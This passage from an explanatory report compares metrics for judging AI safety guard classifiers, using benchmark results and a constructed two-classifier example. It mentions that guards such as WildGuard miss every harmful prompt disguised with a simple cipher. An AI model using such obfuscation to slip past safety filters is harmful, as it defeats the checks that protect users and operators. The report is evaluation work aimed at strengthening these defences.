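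A guard with very low recall in this benchmark may still do its intended job. Llama Guard has its own list of hazards, and its developers may never have meant it to enforce the AI Act. Kang and colleagues also generated their harmful items with language models, so real violations may look different. Still, the reason for a 3% recall matters little to an operator who needs to enforce the GDPR.

An overall score can also hide failures on particular kinds of attack. WildGuard has an F1 of 0.86 on all the prompts in Wu and colleagues' test. On prompts disguised with a simple code, such as a Caesar cipher, its F1 is 0, which means that it detected none of the harmful ones. Two sizes of ShieldGemma both score 0.47 on the disguised prompts, but a program that flagged everything would score the same if 31% of the prompts were harmful. The two sizes have identical scores on disguised prompts, reasoning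 and answers, in both English and Chinese, which suggests that both models flagged every item.

The closest real counterpart to classifier A is InternVL3-8B, one of three models that Al Maruf and colleagues asked to rate the severity of hazards in the road photographs as low, medium or high. It had the highest accuracy of the three, 61.2%, but did not recognize any of the 58 high-severity scenes. Anyone choosing among the models by severity accuracy would have chosen this one. High-severity scenes make up 12% of the test, so they are much more common than the weapons items in the constructed example.

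The severity labels involve some judgment, since one of four student annotators rated each photograph and two reviewers then checked the ratings. But even if several of the 58 labels were wrong, a recall of zero would still be a serious failure. The models' accuracy on the simpler question of whether a photograph contained a hazard was no more informative, because they scored 88.0% to 89.2% and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 89.0%.

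Reporting recall for each category at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids much of this trouble. The model in *Iris Content Guard* catches 78.6% of harmful requests overall, but 87.6% of those about biological weapons and 73.3% of those about non-sexual risks to children. The best competing result for biological weapons is 53.6%. Operators can see how well each model detects the category that matters most to them, whatever its prevalence. The 87.6% figure is based on 97 requests, so it is compatible with a true recall of about 80% to 93%.

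*Iris Content Guard* also checks whether the model recognizes the correct category of harm. It reports how many requests score high enough in any of the 14 categories, and how many score high enough in the correct one. The two counts are the same for biological weapons, at 85 of 97 requests. For non-sexual risks to children they are 66 and 62 of 90, so the model caught four of those requests only through its score for another category.

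### Detecting harm and naming it

A guard can separate harmful from harmless prompts very well and still be poor at identifying the kind of harm. Wu and colleagues tested both abilities in the guards that can name a category, using nine categories such as extremism, cybersecurity and risks involving minors. PolyGuard is a guard model unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark of nearly the same name.

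| Guard model | F1 for harmful or harmless | F1 for naming the category |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.08 |

PolyGuard 8B misses 9.6% of harmful prompts and raises false alarms on 9.1% of harmless ones, which implies a binary MCC of about 0.81. That is the best result on prompts of any guard tested, but PolyGuard's F1 for naming the category is only 0.17. It was trained on data with its own labels, so the low F1 may be partly due to a mismatch between those labels and Wu and colleagues' categories.

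The F1 for naming a category can't be converted into a multi-class MCC, but an example shows how far a guard's binary and multi-class MCCs can differ. Suppose a guard has PolyGuard's miss and false-alarm rates on a test with nine equally common harm categories. It names the right category for one in six of the harmful prompts it flags and uses the nine labels equally often. Its binary MCC is 0.81, but its multi-class MCC is about 1/3. The multi-class coefficient is more informative here because the failure affects every category instead of one rare one.

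Such a failure matters most when the system's response to an alarm depends on the category, for example if it directs people at risk of self-harm to a helpline but sends weapons requests to a security team. Choi and colleagues measured the effect for robots by giving planning models a guard's description of a danger and checking whether the models chose the right precaution. They did so 90.4% of the time when the description gave the correct type of risk and the correct hazard. The figure fell to 78.5% when only the type was wrong, 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong and 28.4% when both were.

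## Measures that give a rare dangerous class its weight

In the constructed test, ten of the 10,000 items are weapons items. Classifier A misses all ten, while classifier B catches them all but raises 100 false alarms. A still scores higher than B on both accuracy and the MCC because the weapons items have so little influence on either measure. An evaluator can increase their influence by giving every class the same weight, by assigning a penalty to each missed weapons item, or by setting a separate requirement for the weapons class.

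### The same weight for every class

Balanced accuracy (the average recall), macro-F1 (the average F1) and the macro-averaged MCC all weight classes equally. So does symmetric balanced accuracy, which Gösgens and colleagues introduced to classification and which also counts precision. With c_k for the correctly labelled items of class k, a_k for its true items, b_k for the labels issued and r for the number of classes, the formula is:

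symmetric balanced accuracy = (1/2r) Σ (c_k/a_k + c_k/b_k)

All four rank B first. The last column shows how many benign items B could mislabel as weapons before it lost that place.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Most false alarms with B still first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.997 | 8,999 |
| Symmetric balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.885 | 8,999 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.750 | 0.790 | 585 |
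| Macro-averaged MCC | 0.749 | 0.812 | 372 |

The figures for A include its undefined scores on weapons as zeros. Leaving them out would put A first on the macro-averaged MCC, but would raise its symmetric balanced accuracy only to 0.875, still just below B's.

The corresponding limits for accuracy and the multi-class MCC were 9 and 10 false alarms. Balanced accuracy has a far higher limit, since B could flag all but one of the 9,000 benign items as weapons and still beat A. Luciana Ferrer's *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* explains that balanced accuracy is equivalent to weighting each error in inverse proportion to the size of its true class. There are 900 times as many benign items as weapons items, so one missed weapons item counts as much as 900 false alarms.

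That ratio comes from the composition of the test set and nobody chose it, although some operators would accept it for weapons. It would be about 9,000 if the test had one weapons item instead of ten, and 1 if every class had the same number of items. A category of trivial offences as rare as weapons would get the same weight.

Gösgens and colleagues recommend symmetric balanced accuracy when there are many classes because it lacks only the distance property, whatever the number of classes. The multi-class MCC also loses monotonicity. In their nine-item example, an extra error raises the MCC from 0.400 to 0.411 but lowers symmetric balanced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.52. Macro-averaging preserves monotonicity, so the error also lowers the macro-averaged MCC, from 0.46 to 0.38.

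Ordinary balanced accuracy is also monotone, so the symmetric version's only formal advantage is that swapping true and predicted labels leaves the score unchanged, which matters little for a filter. Its precision terms are more useful because they penalize false alarms more heavily. B's 100 false alarms lower its score by 0.003 under balanced accuracy and by 0.115 under the symmetric version.

Including precision, as the symmetric version of balanced accuracy does, can change a ranking considerably. When Gösgens and colleagues tested seven algorithms on film reviews, FastText came second by balanced accuracy but fifth by both the symmetric version and accuracy. In their rain forecasts, balanced accuracy and the symmetric version disagreed in 40.4% of comparisons, while the symmetric version and the MCC disagreed in 11.4%.

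Equal weights also protect each class less as the number of classes grows. With four classes, a fall in one class's recall from 100% to zero lowers balanced accuracy by 25 points. With Llama Guard 3's fifteen classes it lowers it by 6.7 points, and with 50 by 2. A classifier that stopped detecting one of 50 categories could make up the loss by improving its recall on each of the others by just over two points. A subject's weight also depends on how the developer divides up the harms. Splitting "weapons" into biological, chemical and nuclear gives the subject three shares of the average instead of one.

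Ferrer objects more fundamentally to averages of one-against-the-rest scores, such as macro-F1. These averages treat the task as a set of separate detection problems, in which an item could receive several labels or none, but the classifier gives each item exactly one label. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* calls such averages bad practice for that reason. The objection is weaker for risk classifiers that score each harm separately, since Ferrer accepts the averages when the task really is a set of separate detection problems.

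### Weighting items inside the coefficient

Someone who wants to keep the MCC can give more weight to the items that matter. Cortez and Krishnamoorthy (2025), in *Weighted MCC*, had in mind aerial images, where plots of land differ in area, and self-driving cars, where a pixel of road beside a parked vehicle matters more than one in the middle of the lane. Each item n gets a weight S_n. For two classes, the four counts in the confusion matrix become sums of weights, so a true positive with a weight of 20 adds 20 to TP. For more classes, the weights enter the means and covariances from which Gorodkin's coefficient is built:

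weighted mean = Σ S_n x_n / Σ S_n

The effect is the same as copying each item S_n times. If every weapons item has weight w and everything else has weight 1, the constructed test gives:

| Weight of a weapons item | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.950 |
| 9 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| 100 | 0.692 | 0.972 |

B takes the lead at a weight of about ten, which makes sense because B has ten times as many errors as A.

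Weights are always partly guesswork, so it matters whether a small change in them could greatly change the coefficient. Cortez and Krishnamoorthy present two theorems on this. For two classes, if no weight changes by more than ε, the coefficient changes by at most ε times a constant. For B's weapons label with equal weights, that constant is around 10¹⁹, so the theorem proves that the coefficient varies continuously with the weights but gives no practical assurance that small changes have small effects.

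For more than two classes, they state a bound proportional to ε². This can't be correct, because a smooth function that obeyed such a bound for every small change would have zero slope everywhere, so the weights would have no effect. The table is better evidence of stability, at least for this example. Doubling the weapons weight from 10 to 20 changes A's score by 0.04 and B's by less than 0.01.

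Cortez and Krishnamoorthy tested the weighted MCC on simulated labels for 150 items. The first 50 items had a weight of 1, the next 50 had 100 and the last 50 had 10,000. Half the predictions were right, except in one block of 50 items where 0%, 50% or 100% were right. They moved this block along the sequence and averaged the scores over 100 samples at each position. The ordinary MCC was the same wherever the block was. The weighted MCC stayed near zero until more than half of the block was among the heaviest items, then rose if the block's predictions were right and fell if they were wrong. A three-class version gave similar results. With weights this extreme, the last 50 items almost entirely determine the score, so the experiments confirm that the formula responds to weights but don't show that it selects better classifiers on real data.

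The weighted coefficient assigns weights to items rather than errors, which is a drawback for filters. A weapons request mislabeled as harassment lowers the coefficient about as much as one mislabeled as benign, although a system that blocks every harmful category would stop the first and let the second through. The evaluator also has to decide how much more a weapons item matters than a benign one, and the unweighted MCC was attractive partly because it did not require that decision.

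### Expected cost

Expected cost makes the decision explicit for every kind of error. The evaluator fills in a cost matrix, in which c_ij is the cost of giving label j to an item of class i. With P_i for the prevalence of class i and R_ij for the share of its items that receive label j,

expected cost = Σ c_ij P_i R_ij

summed over all classes i and labels j. The costs below are invented for the constructed test, with one false alarm as the unit. They assume a system that blocks every harmful category, so confusing two harms costs little.

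| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled harassment | Labelled self-harm | Labelled weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weapons | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A's ten misses cost 200 in total, or 0.020 per item. B's 100 false alarms cost 100, or 0.010 per item. B is better whenever a missed weapons item costs more than ten false alarms, and the other entries in the matrix don't affect this comparison. A classifier that labelled the ten weapons items as harassment would cost only 0.001 per item, even though its MCC would match A's to four decimal places.

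A cost of 0.020 is hard to interpret by itself, so Ferrer recommends dividing it by the cost of the best constant decision. Here that decision is to label everything benign, which would cost 0.45 per item. Every other constant label would cost at least 0.93. A's normalized expected cost is therefore 0.020/0.45, or 0.044, and B's is 0.022. A value of 1 means the classifier does no better than the best constant decision, and a value above 1 means it does worse.

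On that scale A still looks excellent, because most of the 0.45 comes from harassment and self-harm, which A detects perfectly. Normalizing for one category at a time solves this. For weapons against everything else, the weighted errors from passing every item would total 200, the same as A's, so A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.50. If a missed weapons item counted as much as 1,000 false alarms, even A's overall figure would rise to 1.08, meaning that blocking all traffic would do less damage than running A.

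The choice of reference point matters more than it may appear. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a weighted accuracy, in which each positive item has weight w and each negative one 1 − w:

weighted accuracy = (w·TP + (1 − w)·TN) / (w·P + (1 − w)·N)

Here P and N are the numbers of positive and negative items, and w is the penalty for a miss divided by the sum of the penalties for a miss and a false alarm. In their example, 20 of 100 items are positive and a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. A program that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 80% but a weighted accuracy of only 31%. A classifier that correctly identifies 15 of the positives and 50 of the negatives has an accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of 71%.

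Lombardo and colleagues prove that ranking by weighted accuracy is the same as ranking by total cost when costs don't vary from item to item. But the scale runs from getting everything right to getting everything wrong, and few classifiers come near the bottom. For weapons against everything else, with a cost ratio of 20, A has a weighted accuracy of 0.980 and B has 0.990. A reader would not guess from 0.980 that A finds no weapons items. The same errors and costs give normalized expected costs of 1.00 for A and 0.50 for B.

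The expected cost has two other features that suit risk classifiers. The evaluator can set the prevalences P_i to those expected in deployment, rather than those of the test set, without resampling. The possible decisions can also differ from the classes, so the cost matrix can include a column for "send to a human reviewer", whereas the MCC can't include a decision that isn't a class. In a two-class simulation by Ferrer, the expected cost with calibrated probabilities was 0.047. Allowing the system to abstain at a tenth of the cost of an error reduced it to 0.025, and the system abstained on 14.1% of items.

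The measure has long been used outside mainstream machine learning. Ferrer notes that it is standard in speech research for speaker verification and language recognition, including in evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST.

### Who decides what a miss costs?

Nobody knows what cost to assign to a missed weapons request. Most such requests would lead to nothing even if the model answered them, but a very few might lead to many deaths. Lombardo and colleagues, who favour cost-based evaluation, list the difficulty of estimating costs first among its limitations and add that costs often vary from one item to the next. Two laboratories could also choose different costs in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about A and B, or a developer could choose costs that make its own product look good.

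Ferrer (2025) answers in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* that the other measures already imply costs, describing the error rate and the balanced error rate as special cases of expected cost. Accuracy gives a missed weapons item the same weight as one false alarm, while balanced accuracy gives it the same weight as 900 false alarms on this test. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, similarly translate a range of common measures into expected losses. Lombardo and colleagues object that conventional metrics set these costs in an "uncontrolled and potentially incorrect manner".

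This is a good answer to anyone who prefers accuracy in the belief that accuracy avoids value judgments. The argument needs a qualification for the MCC, which doesn't correspond to any fixed weighting of errors. Near a perfect score, though, the MCC treats a missed weapons item and a false alarm as about equally bad. An operator who finds a ratio of 20 between the two arbitrary should find a ratio of about 1 harder to defend.

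This answer doesn't settle which costs to use, but evaluators often don't need exact ones. To choose between A and B, they only need to know whether a missed weapons request is worse than ten false alarms. They can publish this break-even ratio and leave the judgment to the reader. If the plausible range for the cost of a miss includes the break-even point, they can average over the range. With the cost of a false alarm fixed, expected cost is linear in the cost of a miss, so only the average matters. If an operator thinks a miss is equally likely to cost the same as either 5 or 100 false alarms, the average is 52.5, and A's ten misses cost the same as 525 false alarms, compared with 100 for B.

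Lombardo and colleagues define an averaged version of weighted accuracy for the same purpose. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives training losses from various distributions over costs, and shows that one of these distributions produces a family of losses that includes cross-entropy and squared error. A proper scoring rule is therefore a kind of expected cost for someone who hasn't settled on the costs. Flores and colleagues found in their survey that conference papers seldom use such rules.

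Costs can also vary within a class, since a vague question about explosives is less dangerous than a request for a working design. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) gives each item its own cost, derived for example from how far the annotators' votes were from a tie. Its "normalized excess cost", which differs from Ferrer's normalized expected cost, equals the ordinary error rate when all costs are the same. Some models with a 5% error rate had an excess cost of only 1.8%, which means most of their mistakes were on ambiguous items. Using the costs in training gave inconsistent benefits.

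Vote margins are a risky source of error weights for weapons, however, because they measure how clear an item is, not how much harm it could do. Annotators may well disagree about a disguised request for a pathogen, and this method would then give little weight to missing it.

### Requirements instead of averages

Some evaluators report misses and false alarms separately instead of weighing them against each other. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for specialized fields, reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate alongside F1 and calls the miss rate the most critical of its measures for safety-critical applications. *BanglaShield* (2026) sorts Bangla prompts into four severity levels. Besides macro-F1, it reports the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier labels safe and the share it places at too low a level.

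The distinction between those two rates is useful. Suppose harassment is level 1, self-harm level 2 and weapons level 3. A classifier that labels every weapons request as harassment has an unsafe-as-safe rate of zero and an under-severity rate of 1%, while A has 1% on both. But both rates pool all the harms, so a classifier can miss every weapons request and still have a rate of only 1%, which looks very good.

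*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) merges only the severe cases. Two of its measures are the recall on events with a cost of 5 or more, which in its setting are near misses and collisions, and the share of the total cost of all failures that the classifier catches. With the invented costs above, the severe classes would be self-harm and weapons, and A would catch 290 of their 300 items (96.7%) and 95.6% of the total cost. Neither measure counts false alarms, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% on both.

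The lowest recall of any class is zero whenever the classifier misses every item in a class, however many classes there are. It is 0% for A and 98.9% for B, whose weakest class is "benign". Because the measure depends only on the weakest class, A's score would still be zero if A began flagging half of all benign items or lost half its recall on harassment.

The lowest recall is also very noisy when classes are small. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 90% for each of fourteen harms, and the test has ten items per harm. There is a 64% chance that at least one harm will show a recall of 70% or less. With 300 items per harm, the lowest recall would typically be about 87%. Comparing guards by their lowest recall therefore penalizes those tested on more categories or smaller samples.

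A more flexible method, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach, sets a minimum recall for each critical class and then chooses the classifier with the fewest errors elsewhere. It doesn't require assigning a numerical weight to each type of error. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies a related idea when building its data, using risk tiers so that the balance between misses and false alarms can differ across families of harm. It also measures each subcategory separately to locate failures.

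Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, extend the approach to many classes by connecting it to the problem of minimizing cost. The connection shows that a required recall still implies costs, because raising the minimum for weapons has the same effect as raising the cost of missing a weapons item until the classifier reaches that minimum. Ferrer suggests working out this implied cost as a check. In one of Ferrer's hypothetical cases, an evaluator requires a recall of 95% because misses are so serious, then finds that the requirement is too weak for its purpose, since on the data in question it implies that false alarms are twice as costly as misses.

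A minimum also lets a small difference in recall decide the outcome. If the rule is 90% recall on weapons, a filter with 90% recall passes even if it flags half of all benign traffic, while one with 89% recall fails even if it raises hardly any false alarms. With ten weapons items, the outcome also depends partly on chance. A classifier with a true recall of 80% has a 38% chance of catching at least nine of the ten and so passing, and one with a true recall of 95% has a 9% chance of failing.

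Applying the rule to the lower confidence bound instead of the observed recall makes a classifier much less likely to pass by luck. But no classifier could then pass on ten items, because it would have to detect at least 29 without a miss to support a recall of 90%. The method of calculating the interval also matters. *BanglaShield* obtains its intervals by resampling the test items 1,000 times. This common technique fails when a classifier detects every item, because every resample then contains only detected items. For ten out of ten, the interval would run from 100% to 100%.

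*Iris Content Guard* reports recall for 14 categories at a fixed false-alarm rate, which allows classifiers to be compared at the same rate. This measure requires the scores behind the labels, and it can distinguish between models whose labels are identical. Two models described earlier share A's labels, but if false alarms were limited to 2% of benign items, one would catch all ten weapons items and the other would catch none.

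Ferrer criticizes the usual way of calculating such figures, in which the evaluator picks the threshold on the test data itself. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance, and it will produce a somewhat different false-alarm rate on new traffic. Each classifier's threshold also implies different costs. In addition, a fixed limit can exclude a classifier over a small difference. B flags 1.1% of benign items, so a 1% limit excludes it and a 2% limit admits it, although ten fewer false alarms would have satisfied the stricter limit. Ferrer instead proposes finding the cost ratio at which a baseline system reaches the required rate, then comparing all systems by their normalized expected cost at that ratio.

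### A report on classifiers A and B

No measure above is sufficient alone, but a short report can contain what an operator needs. It starts with the confusion matrices.

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled harassment | Labelled self-harm | Labelled weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classifier A:* benign | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harassment | 0 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| self-harm | 0 | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| weapons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
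| *Classifier B:* benign | 8,900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| harassment | 0 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| self-harm | 0 | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The summary below uses 95% intervals, which are one-sided where the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Costs are measured in false alarms, with a missed weapons request assumed to equal 20. The three prevalences cover a range the operator considers plausible, with harassment and self-harm held constant.

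| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on weapons | 0% (at most 26%) | 100% (at least 74%) |
| Recall on self-harm | 100% (at least 99.0%) | 100% (at least 99.0%) |
| Recall on harassment | 100% (at least 99.6%) | 100% (at least 99.6%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0% (at most 0.03%) | 1.11% (0.91% to 1.35%) |
| Cost per 10,000 items with 1 weapons request | 20 | 100 |
| Cost per 10,000 items with 10 weapons requests | 200 | 100 |
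| Cost per 10,000 items with 100 weapons requests | 2,000 | 99 |
| Multi-class MCC | 0.995 (0.991 to 0.998) | 0.950 (0.940 to 0.959) |

The top line shows why an operator worried about weapons can't use A, although someone who read only the last line would conclude that A is clearly better, because the MCC intervals don't overlap. The top line also shows that the evidence for B is thin. If B's true recall on weapons is only 74%, its cost at the middle prevalence is about 152 instead of 100. More weapons items would be the most useful addition to the test.

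Someone has to decide which measure in a table like this determines the choice of classifier. Hand and colleagues warn that with several measures, each classifier may win on some of them, and that the preferences can even be circular, with one classifier beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* advises choosing the metric before the models or even the data, and not changing it after seeing the results. A reasonable rule for a weapons filter would be to require a minimum recall on weapons, then choose the classifier with the lowest expected cost among those that meet it.

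The cost lines also show that A is sometimes the better choice. If only one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, B raises about 100 false alarms for each weapons request it stops, so A is better unless a miss is worse than about 100 false alarms.
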